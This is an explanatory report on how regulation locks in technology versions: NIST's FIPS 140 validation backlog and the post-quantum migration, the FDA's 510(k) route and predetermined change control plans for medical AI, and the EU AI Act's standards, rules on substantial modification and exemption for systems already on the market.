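According to ABI Research's market study *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, validation can cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months, and the wait before NIST begins its review is almost two years.

More recent evidence suggests a shorter wait. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* tracks a Fortinet module for wireless access points that waited 183 days for a review and then spent 111 days in coordination. NIST and the laboratory then exchanged comments several times, and the module was still on the list after 348 days. Geomys, which maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic module, reported that the queue had moved "unusually fast" and that fewer than 40 modules were ahead of its own.

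Lawlor (2025), of the test laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in NIST's validation queue in September 2025 and only seven certificates issued in August and September. At that pace, NIST would have needed about five years to clear the queue, which is also how long a certificate lasts. Lawlor estimated that about 15 people worked on the whole programme. He reported a forecast that the queue would be gone by mid-2026.

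The laboratories were still testing many modules that had not yet reached NIST. Lawlor counted 243 in September 2025, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) listed 233 the following June. Most estimates of waiting times come from companies that sell testing or validated modules, and those companies have some reason to stress how hard the process is.

Software developers release new versions without waiting for validation. Geomys shipped a newer version of its module with Go 1.26 while validation was still held up by a missing certificate for the part that generates random numbers. The module's algorithms already had a certificate, which lists 3,366 tested combinations of algorithm and computer system. Ordinary users got the improvements at once, but anyone who needed a validated module had to stay with an older one.

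### The retirement of FIPS 140-2

Cryptographic modules must meet the FIPS 140 standard. NIST approved the current version, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019, according to its *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. Certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, moved to the historical list after September 21, 2026. Agencies may keep modules with these certificates in existing systems but should not put them in new ones.

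The deadline ended approvals under an outdated standard, something OSHA has not managed to do with its 1971 exposure limits. But it also removed sound modules whose replacements were still waiting for review. Lawlor noted that by October 2025, vendors could no longer submit changes to modules certified under FIPS 140-2. For almost a year, a vendor that patched one of these modules needed a full new validation to have the patched version certified. An expiry date works well only if reviewers can keep up with renewals. Florida's commission has six models to review every two years, while NIST has hundreds of modules.

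### Attempts to shorten the queue

NIST began reviewing modules under FIPS 140-3 in 2022 and had finished only 19 by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. It then offered interim certificates for modules submitted before 2024. The test laboratory atsec explained in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* that these lasted two years instead of five because the reviewers checked less. atsec thought the queue had improved a lot by late 2024, but Lawlor judged a year later that the interim certificates had not significantly reduced waiting times. They also postponed some of the work, since vendors had to renew them sooner.

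NIST later decided to focus its reviews on certain parts of simpler software modules. It is also automating some of the work, and a demonstration server went live in 2025, according to atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*. In June 2026 the president ordered NIST to speed up validation within 180 days, by December 19.

In a smaller change, NIST moved its lists of approved methods from dated publications to web pages that it can update faster, as its *CMVP-Approved Security Functions and Methods* explains. It previously had to revise a publication whenever it added or withdrew a method.

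These measures shorten the wait for a new certificate, but each certificate still covers one exact version. The US Food and Drug Administration addresses this problem in medical software by approving some future changes in advance. In 2025, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, made an exception that lets cloud providers run patched versions of a validated module before those versions have their own certificates.

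### Post-quantum standards

AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so two strangers on the internet first have to agree on a key while others may be listening. They do this with public-key algorithms, such as RSA and elliptic-curve methods, which also produce digital signatures. These algorithms rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. For RSA, the problem is finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number.

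A powerful enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that widely used public-key algorithms rely on. Nobody is known to have built one, but an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. NIST therefore started another open competition in 2016, for public-key algorithms that would resist both quantum and ordinary computers. In August 2024 it published the first three as standards. ML-KEM establishes keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures.

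The competition also showed that a serious flaw can survive years of public scrutiny. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke a candidate called SIKE with about an hour of computing on a single processor core.

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, set binding dates for the most important civilian systems. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) added a phased plan for the rest. National security systems have separate rules (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

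| Deadline | Systems | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| From January 1, 2027 | New purchases for national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms |
| End of 2030 | High-value and high-impact civilian systems | Post-quantum key establishment |
| End of 2031 | The same civilian systems | Post-quantum signatures |
| 2035 | Remaining civilian federal systems | Full migration, depending on risk and available products |

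Keys come before signatures in the migration, probably because an adversary can record a message and decrypt it years later, while forging a signature is mostly useful while people still rely on it. Under NIST's timetable, agencies may keep using weaker versions of the old algorithms during the migration after 2030 but may not use the old algorithms after 2035, according to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

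### The findings of December 2026

These dates were based mainly on guesses about when a quantum computer would arrive. Then AI models found weaknesses in algorithms already in use. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

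Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so patching one product cannot remove them. The two companies brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

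Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in use. Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional", but the NCSC kept its existing target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

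Outside experts had little information. On December 3, before the companies' statement, those who spoke to Geller (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to move quickly (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). One cryptographer told Paoletto that a warning of this kind from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

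This secrecy departs from the way NIST chose AES, when anyone could read an attack and check it. It is reasonable while so many systems still use the old algorithms, since publishing the methods would help attackers first. But it also hurts everyone else. For example, a hospital with money to replace only half its equipment this year can't tell which equipment depends on the weakened algorithms.

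Two days before the agencies' warning, Anthropic published unrelated research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The research described a theoretical quantum attack with no practical effect on today's systems, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run, as Otto reported. The NSA's guidance left both standards unchanged.

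That was a sensible decision, because the old algorithms have known weaknesses and the doubt about the new ones is theoretical. But the alternatives are limited. SLH-DSA does not depend on lattices and can serve as a fallback for signatures, although its signatures are larger and slower to produce. For key establishment, Vought's memo lists ML-KEM as the only finished standard and mentions HQC as a future possibility. Agencies may have to replace the new algorithms too, and that change will be much cheaper if they prepare for it now.

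### Designing systems so that algorithms can be swapped

NIST (2025) uses the term crypto agility for the ability to replace algorithms without losing security or interrupting operations. An agile program reads its choice of algorithm from a settings file and calls a separate library to do the encryption, so an administrator can change algorithms without waiting for a new version of the program. The systems that store keys must also handle keys of different types and sizes.

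Two computers can negotiate in the same way. A web browser sends a list of the methods it supports, and the server picks one that both have. A company can therefore add ML-KEM before its customers do and still connect to those with only the older methods. This removes most of the penalty for moving first, which kept the hundred firms in the earlier example on their old model. Whitehouse says post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of UK internet traffic, years before any deadline, and this negotiation helps explain why. People who use reputable online services and install automatic updates get it without doing anything else.

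An attacker who interferes with the negotiation may be able to make both sides choose the weakest method they share. In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of encryption in products sold abroad. Many servers still supported the weak export keys in 2015, when researchers showed that an attacker could force some browsers to accept them. Organisations therefore have to remove old methods as well as add new ones, and Vought's memo tells agencies to make sure they can restrict devices to acceptable algorithms.

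A system can also use an old and a new algorithm together. In such a hybrid, the two sides establish one secret with each algorithm and combine the secrets into the final key, so an attacker has to break both algorithms. This protects against a hidden flaw in the newer algorithm, but it takes more computing and code, and Vought calls it an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

Older equipment is the most expensive part. Some devices have the algorithm built into a chip or too little memory for the larger keys and signatures, so their owners have to replace them. Organisations first have to find out where they use encryption, which few have fully recorded. Chris Hickman, the chief security officer of Keyfactor, told Otto that the challenge would be greatest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff. Keyfactor sells products for this work, but his claim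 is plausible, because a small water company has to do the same search as a large bank with far fewer engineers.

Cryptographic agility helps with validation only if the module already contains the replacement algorithm. If NIST has certified a module with both SLH-DSA and ML-DSA, an agency can switch between them in the settings without losing the module's certificate. If the vendor has to add a new algorithm, the module needs a new validation. A validation that takes 18 to 30 months and starts in December 2026 would end between June 2028 and June 2029. A vendor that then had to add another algorithm for key establishment would have 18 to 30 months left before the 2030 deadline, about as long as one more validation takes.

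## FDA clearance of medical AI and pre-approved updates

An improved medical AI system can face the same obstacle as a patched encryption module, because the regulator has reviewed only the earlier version. In the United States that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which treats software for diagnosing or treating patients as a medical device. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026. FDA's list of these devices had 1,614 entries in September, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None of the listed devices uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

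FDA clears a new medical AI product by comparing it with an older device. It does not tell hospitals which of these products to use.

### How the 510(k) route works

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and nearly all medical AI falls in the middle one. To sell a device in this class, a manufacturer usually files an application called a 510(k), which must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the comparison covers intended use, technology and performance. The two devices can use different technology if the difference raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness.

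FDA can clear software that flags bleeding in brain scans without a clinical trial. The company picks a cleared product with the same purpose, called the predicate, and runs its software on a few hundred old scans that doctors have already diagnosed. It then reports how many bleeds the software caught and how many false alarms it raised. FDA can clear the software if the results are about as good as the predicate's. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 691 AI devices that FDA had cleared by July 2023. Data from a randomised trial were reported for only six. Where the public summary gave a sample size, the median was 300.

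If no predicate exists, the company can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category of device with its own requirements. The new device can then become a predicate for later ones. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. The FDA cleared 96.7 percent of the 691 devices through the 510(k) route.

The predicate also determines a new device's classification, special requirements and required evidence, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*. Companies have a good reason to find a predicate, because authorization is usually faster with one. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that in 2024 FDA took a median of 151 days to authorize an AI device through the 510(k) route, which requires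 a predicate, and 372 days through De Novo, which does not.

### Why cleared AI rarely changes

FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. This suits a scalpel, but a machine learning model could improve every few months as its manufacturer trains it on more scans. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new 510(k). FDA is more lenient than NIST is with encryption modules, since a manufacturer can make a minor change and just record it. But a change that makes the model noticeably more accurate will usually be big enough to need a review.

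Most manufacturers therefore sell a locked model, which gives the same output for the same input until they release a new version. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues point out in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) that data the manufacturer could have learned from between releases go unused. The advantage of locking is that doctors get the exact version the company tested. But unlike approval of a Florida hurricane model, a 510(k) clearance does not expire, so the manufacturer never has to show that the old version is still good enough.

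### The predicates of 2024

If the 510(k) route kept old AI designs in place, new devices should cite old predicates, and many should cite the same few. Almarie and colleagues checked this for every AI device that the FDA authorised in 2024.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AI devices authorised | 168 |
| Cleared through the 510(k) route | 159 |
| With a primary predicate in the public record | 155 |
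| Distinct primary predicates | 141 |
| Predicates that were themselves AI devices | 91 (64.5%) |
| Predicates that more than one 2024 device cited | 14 (9.9%) |
| Median age of the predicate | 2.2 years |
| Devices with a plan for pre-approved changes | 28 (16.7%) |

More than half of the predicates had entered the market in 2022 or 2023, although the oldest dated from 2006. Predicates that used AI had a median age of 1.9 years, compared with 2.8 years for the others. Few predicates were used for more than one device, and 126 of the 155 new devices relied on a single predicate.

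### What longer family trees show

Going back only one generation, as Almarie and colleagues did, can be misleading. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the full ancestry of surgical meshes, the sheets that surgeons use to reinforce weak tissue. For the meshes that FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, the immediate predicates were on average 4.5 years old. But those predicates had their own predicates, going back an average of seven generations.

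Of the 74 new meshes with usable records, 52 trace back to meshes sold before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to prove that a device was safe or effective. The other 22 could not be traced that far because paperwork was missing. Zargar and Carr attribute 97 percent of the devices in the tree to six of these early meshes.

A bad design can spread in the same way. Manufacturers had recalled three of the ancestral meshes for design or material flaws that caused serious harm, but only after three to five years on the market, which was long enough for the meshes to become predicates. Of the 74 new meshes, 12 descended from at least one of them. Similarly, Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, found that every device on the market for giving patients nitric oxide descended from one recalled for a design flaw.

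AI devices could have equally long chains. Seven generations of 2.2 years each would reach back about 15 years from 2024, to a time before deep learning was common in image analysis.

A new device can work differently from its predicate, however. More than a third of the predicates in the 2024 group did not use AI, so the new products cannot have inherited a model from them. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a study of products for intensive care, lists several whose predicates dealt with different conditions, body parts and types of image.

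A new surgical mesh may copy the material of an old one, flaws included, while an AI device mainly inherits a standard of proof. It only has to be about as good as its predicate, even if better products are available, and if the predicate's tests were too small or too easy, FDA may accept similar tests again. Lin and colleagues warn that small added risks can build up over generations of devices. If each device could be one percentage point less accurate than its predicate and still count as equivalent, accuracy could fall by seven points over seven generations.

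The studies therefore give little reason to think that the 510(k) route keeps old AI designs in use. Hospitals can buy any cleared product, and newer products quickly replace older ones as predicates. There is a stronger case that individual products become locked in after FDA clears them.

### Declines that nobody reports

A locked model can become less accurate when the hospital using it changes, for example by buying new scanners or beginning to treat older patients. Suppose the brain-scan software catches 90 of every 100 bleeds when FDA clears it, but only 80 after the hospital replaces its scanners. Doctors knew that it would miss some, so no single missed bleed looks like a malfunction. Somebody would have to check hundreds of cases to notice the decline.

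FDA's database of adverse events collects reports of individual malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Afdideh and colleagues explain that manufacturers do not have to report a gradual decline in performance because it is none of these. They cite Babic and colleagues, who reviewed 943 adverse events and 823 AI devices and judged the system insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. Lin and colleagues found reports for only 36 of the 691 devices they studied. The other 655 may all work well, but the database cannot distinguish devices that work well from those with unreported errors.

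Hospitals could catch some declines in a model's performance by monitoring its input data. Afdideh and colleagues tested a statistical alarm on records from a public data set about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The alarm compares new patients with a reference group from one hospital. It went off for every batch of at least 500 patients from a different hospital and raised no false alarms on patients from the original hospital. But it detects only differences in the patients' data. It would miss a change in how those data relate to the disease, and it does not measure whether the predictions are still right.

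In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress has since ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor these devices after they go on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Plans for pre-approved changes

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a list of future changes, with tests, that FDA approves in advance so that the manufacturer can make them without a new application. FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, a plan has three parts:

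- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance that the manufacturer expects afterwards. It also states whether people or software will make the change, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the pass marks for each test.
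- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

For the brain-scan software, a plan could cover retraining on new scans, accepting images from another brand of scanner, or adding the patient's age as an input. It could also cover extending the software to a group of patients for whom the company previously had too little data.

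Every change in the plan has to stay within the device's intended use, so the plan could not turn the software into a tumour detector. A device cleared through the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It will consider plans in which the software updates itself, but regards them as more complex. If a company departs from its plan, for instance by releasing an update that failed a test, FDA can generally treat the device as illegal to sell and may seize it. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

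If a predicate has a PCCP, the law also requires competitors to compare their new devices with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Suppose the brain-scan software caught 80 percent of bleeds when FDA cleared it and catches 90 percent after two planned updates. A competitor that uses it as a predicate has to match the 80 percent. This is understandable, because FDA has not reviewed the results of the updates, but it means the older performance remains the standard until the manufacturer gets the updated device through a new review.

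### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 related diseases because the treatment differs. When the scans are inconclusive, the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes the output as additional information for doctors to use when referring a patient, not as a diagnosis by itself.

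*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve under its PCCP. Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a vision transformer, a type of neural network that relates every part of an image to every other part. The new network also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Version 2 combines the new network's output with version 1's. If the patient's forced vital capacity is missing, Fibresolve uses version 1 alone.

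The company had set the pass criteria in advance. Sensitivity, the share of IPF patients the system flags, had to be above 30 percent. Specificity, the share of other patients it leaves unflagged, had to be above 80 percent. The company also had to show that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Both versions then analysed scans from the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. The results for thin-slice scans matter most because Fibresolve is meant for these more detailed images.

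| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% (22 of 40) | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Specificity | 82.5% (80 of 97) | 84.5% (82 of 97) |

Version 2 passed, but the gains were small. The two versions disagreed on ten of the 300 patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, version 2 would be right on at least eight of the ten about 5 percent of the time, so the improvement is plausible but unproven. The update made no difference for patients whose lung capacity was still good, who tend to have milder or earlier disease. Both versions caught only 11.8 percent of the IPF cases in that group.

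The tests were designed to rule out a serious loss, not to prove a gain, so a version that caught two or three fewer patients than version 1 could probably also have passed. If a company compares each update only with the one before it, several such losses could add up. Afdideh and colleagues guard against this in their monitoring system by comparing every new version with the same fixed reference.

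Imvaria had already used the same 300 patients to get authorisation for version 1. Reusing them allows a direct comparison of the two versions. But if a company tests one version after another on the same people, it may eventually choose one that does better on those patients by chance and no better on anyone else.

The study dates the plan to Fibresolve's original De Novo authorisation. However, an FDA record (2025) shows that the agency cleared "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" through the 510(k) route on November 7, 2025, after 130 days, and its clearance letter confirms that the decision covered the plan. The product's name suggests that the plan was new. If so, Imvaria had to go through one ordinary review before its first planned update and will save time only from the second update onwards.

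### How far the plans loosen the freeze

The Fibresolve case shows that a plan can cover more than routine retraining, since version 2 has a new type of network and three new inputs. But few companies have such plans. The 28 devices with one in 2024 were a sixth of that year's total. Carvalho and colleagues count only 15 AI devices with a plan up to the end of 2024, so the number is uncertain. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI devices were not using the plans between 2023 and 2025 and called this a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*.

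Use does not seem to have grown much since. Of the 24 AI software products that FDA cleared in March 2026, two had a plan, according to *March 2026* (2026), a count by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics. Almarie and colleagues suspect that manufacturers are unsure how to put the plans into practice. A company also has to write a plan before it knows whether it will want the changes. The number of plans does not measure how many updates companies have made under them.

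The main objection is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, argue that makers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate what they will want to change. They add that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. A company writing a plan in 2018, for example, could not have named a vision transformer, because researchers introduced it two years later.

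The objection holds for new kinds of model and for systems that learn continuously, but it is weaker for everyday maintenance. A manufacturer can predict that hospitals will buy new scanners and that it will need to retrain its model on their images, and predictable changes like these are the most likely to stop a gradual decline in performance. It can also wait to apply for a plan until it knows roughly what the next version will be. An improvement that nobody foresaw still needs an ordinary 510(k). That review takes a median of five months, which is slow for software but far quicker than the changes to mortgage scores or the liver formula.

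PCCPs do little to get a manufacturer to update a product it would rather leave alone. FDA does not count it as a deviation if a company never makes the changes in its plan, so a model whose performance is declining can stay on the market with an approved fix that the company has not applied.

### The proposed change to EU law

In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies check most medical software before it goes on sale. A significant change can require a new assessment, and Freyer and colleagues report that the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to keep their models static. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to bring PCCPs into medical device law, and the European Parliament was still working on the proposal in late August 2026. The EU's AI Act already allows similar pre-planned changes.

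Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but consider them a partial solution. The proposal has no route for models that keep learning from new patients, or for AI agents that consult medical databases whose contents change. They want the authorities to specify the evidence and monitoring needed for changes outside an agreed plan.

Another part of the proposal could keep older AI in use longer. European hospitals may build devices for their own patients without a notified body's assessment if no equivalent product is on the market. Under the proposal, a hospital could keep using such a device for ten years after a commercial equivalent appears. Freyer and colleagues expect this guaranteed period to make hospitals more willing to invest in their own tools. But the change would also leave some AI in routine use for years without the oversight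 that commercial products get, even if the commercial equivalent were more accurate.

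## The EU AI Act's standards, certificates and rules on changed systems

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in many fields besides medicine. It endorses technical standards for building and testing AI, and it can make improving a system more expensive than leaving it alone. It names no approved model, so it cannot entrench one the way the mortgage rules entrenched Classic FICO.

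The Act's most demanding requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives credit assessment as an example of a high-risk use.

A software company that sells banks a system for scoring loan applicants is the system's provider under the Act. It must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate and secure. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but for loan scoring they now start on December 2, 2027.

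### From a legal requirement to a harmonised standard

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure and no test. Standards are meant to supply the details, in four steps:

- The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a standard for a particular requirement.
- A committee of experts drafts it, and national standards bodies gather comments and vote.
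- The Commission checks whether the finished standard reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
- If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

The standard is then a harmonised standard, and following it gives a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to get this far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. If the loan-scoring company follows it, the authorities presume that its internal procedures are adequate, but not that its scores are accurate or fair.

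### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Experts usually take part at their employer's expense, which favours large companies, so some of the companies that must follow the standards also help to write them. Their involvement helps because they know how developers build and test AI systems. The consumer group ANEC also contributed to the first standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and a Council of the EU document describes a task group for involving more of the people affected.

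People outside the committee have trouble following the work. All ongoing projects are confidential, according to the European trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), although anyone can comment once a draft goes out for consultation. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the issue with the Commission on November 27, after a complainant had questioned the Commission about transparency and the mix of experts on the committee, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

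### When an outside body must certify

The maker of the loan-scoring system assesses it without outside help. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires an outside check only for some high-risk systems. The notified bodies that also review medical devices carry out these checks.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Longest certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Loan scoring, hiring, education and other listed uses except biometrics | The provider | None |
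| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies the harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Four years, if a notified body is involved |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body | Four years |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the law on that product specifies | Five years, if a notified body is involved |

Certification in the strict sense, a formal finding by an authorised body, therefore applies to only a small part of Annex III.

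### What following a standard costs a company with a better method

Standards under the Act are voluntary. A provider that uses its own method must be able to show that the method meets the law, and a serious breach of the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, because a lawyer can defend it more easily.

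Suppose the loan-scoring company follows a standard on bias by comparing error rates between men and women, and researchers then develop a test that also detects unfairness to smaller groups. The company can run both tests, keeping the presumption of conformity and paying only for the extra test, so the standard hardly holds it back. The standard becomes an obstacle only if the two methods conflict, for example if the company can pass the new test only by making its result on the old one worse.

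The rules are stricter for biometric systems. If the maker of a face recognition system replaces even part of a harmonised standard with its own method, it can no longer do its own conformity assessment and must pay an outside assessor, called a notified body, to do it. A better method is then worth adopting only if its benefits justify that expense.

The presumption is also tied to a dated version of the standard, EN 18286:2026. If CEN and CENELEC publish a better edition in 2030, companies that follow it will get no presumption until the Commission has reviewed and cited it. This fixed reference is less restrictive than OSHA's exposure limits, because companies may use the newer edition in the meantime if they can defend their choice.

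### Which changes need a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* of the Act gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

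Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies this definition to a system that ranks job applicants. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Much of his reasoning carries over to loan scoring:

| Change to the loan-scoring system | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new repayment records, within limits set in the first assessment | No |
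| The same retraining without such a plan | Unclear, especially if accuracy shifts between groups |
| A bank lowers the cut-off score through the settings | Unclear |
| The company replaces the general-purpose AI model inside the system with a newer one | Probably, if this was unplanned and changes accuracy significantly |
| The company also offers the system for ranking job applicants | Yes, because the purpose has changed |

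The Act therefore has its own version of the FDA's predetermined change control plans, but for loan scoring no authority approves the plan in advance. The company lists the future changes, assesses them and records this in its own documentation. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broad to make this first assessment. A broad one saves work later, so a company has reason to list every change it might want. An authority could still inspect the documents afterwards and conclude that the company had not assessed a change properly.

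Even an unplanned change need not be very expensive. Schnurr cites Commission guidance on EU product rules in general, under which a provider does not have to repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect. If the loan-scoring company adds a data source, for example, it must repeat its accuracy and bias tests but probably not its review of how bank staff can override a score. The new-assessment rule is thus a modest obstacle for companies that certify themselves, but a larger one for makers of biometric systems, who may have to wait for a notified body.

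The rules may discourage banks from changing a system more than they discourage the software company. A bank that substantially modifies a system it bought becomes its provider and takes over the provider's legal duties. It is unclear whether even changing a cut-off counts as a substantial modification, so a cautious bank may keep a setting it knows is wrong for its customers. The 2026 amendment to the Act makes taking over these duties somewhat easier by requiring the original provider to give the new one documentation, information about known weaknesses and technical access.

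The definition also applies to only one system at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide when to raise an alarm. An update that makes the first program more accurate can make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second. A bank that uses separate software to set interest rates from credit scores has the same problem if an update to the scoring system changes what a score of 700 means. The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and Schnurr recommends that they list changes that do and do not count, as existing guidance for medical software does.

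### The exemption for systems already on the market

Article 111 creates the strongest incentive to leave a system alone. It exempts high-risk systems from the Act's high-risk duties if they are on the market before those duties take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. For loan scoring, the cut-off is now December 2, 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but a system for private banks can stay exempt indefinitely.

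As an example with invented figures, suppose our company launches its system in 2026 and develops a better model in 2028. The new model would cost €200,000 to develop and bring in €200,000 a year for four years. Releasing it would end the exemption, and full compliance would cost €400,000 at first and €100,000 a year afterwards. A competitor that launched in 2028 already pays for compliance, so the same improvement would require only a partial reassessment, costing €50,000.

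| Over four years | Exempt company | Competitor already under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extra income | €800,000 | €800,000 |
| Development | −€200,000 | −€200,000 |
| Added cost of compliance | −€800,000 | −€50,000 |
| **Gain from improving** | **−€200,000** | **€550,000** |

The exempt company keeps its old model, but this result depends heavily on the cost of compliance. The company would go ahead with the change if compliance cost less than €600,000. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission's original impact assessment put the maximum cost for companies at €10,000, but that the Commission has since said several of its estimates may have been too low. At €10,000, the exemption would hardly ever stop a worthwhile improvement.

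The money pays for checks that protect loan applicants. An old model without those checks can be bad for applicants because it is less accurate and nobody has to look for bias in it, though other laws, including those on data protection, still apply.

How much a company can change a system before losing the exemption is also uncertain. Article 111 refers to "significant changes" in design, while the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) uses "substantially modified". A recital in the original Act treats the two as equivalent in substance. But whether a modification is substantial depends partly on what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment, and an exempt system never had one, so its provider cannot safely rely on a list of pre-planned changes. If regulators count retraining as a change of design, a provider might avoid retraining an exempt loan model to keep the exemption.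 The model could then slowly become less accurate as the economy changes, much as a medical AI model can after a hospital replaces its scanners.

Some providers will lose the exemption even if they want to keep it. If the loan-scoring system relies on a general-purpose model rented from another company, the provider has to replace that model when the company retires it. Banks also expect suppliers to rebuild credit models from time to time. The exemption is most likely to preserve systems that run entirely on the provider's own software and have customers who seldom complain.

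### Mechanisms for keeping the rules current

The Act contains more update mechanisms than most of the older regimes, but several do not reach loan scoring.

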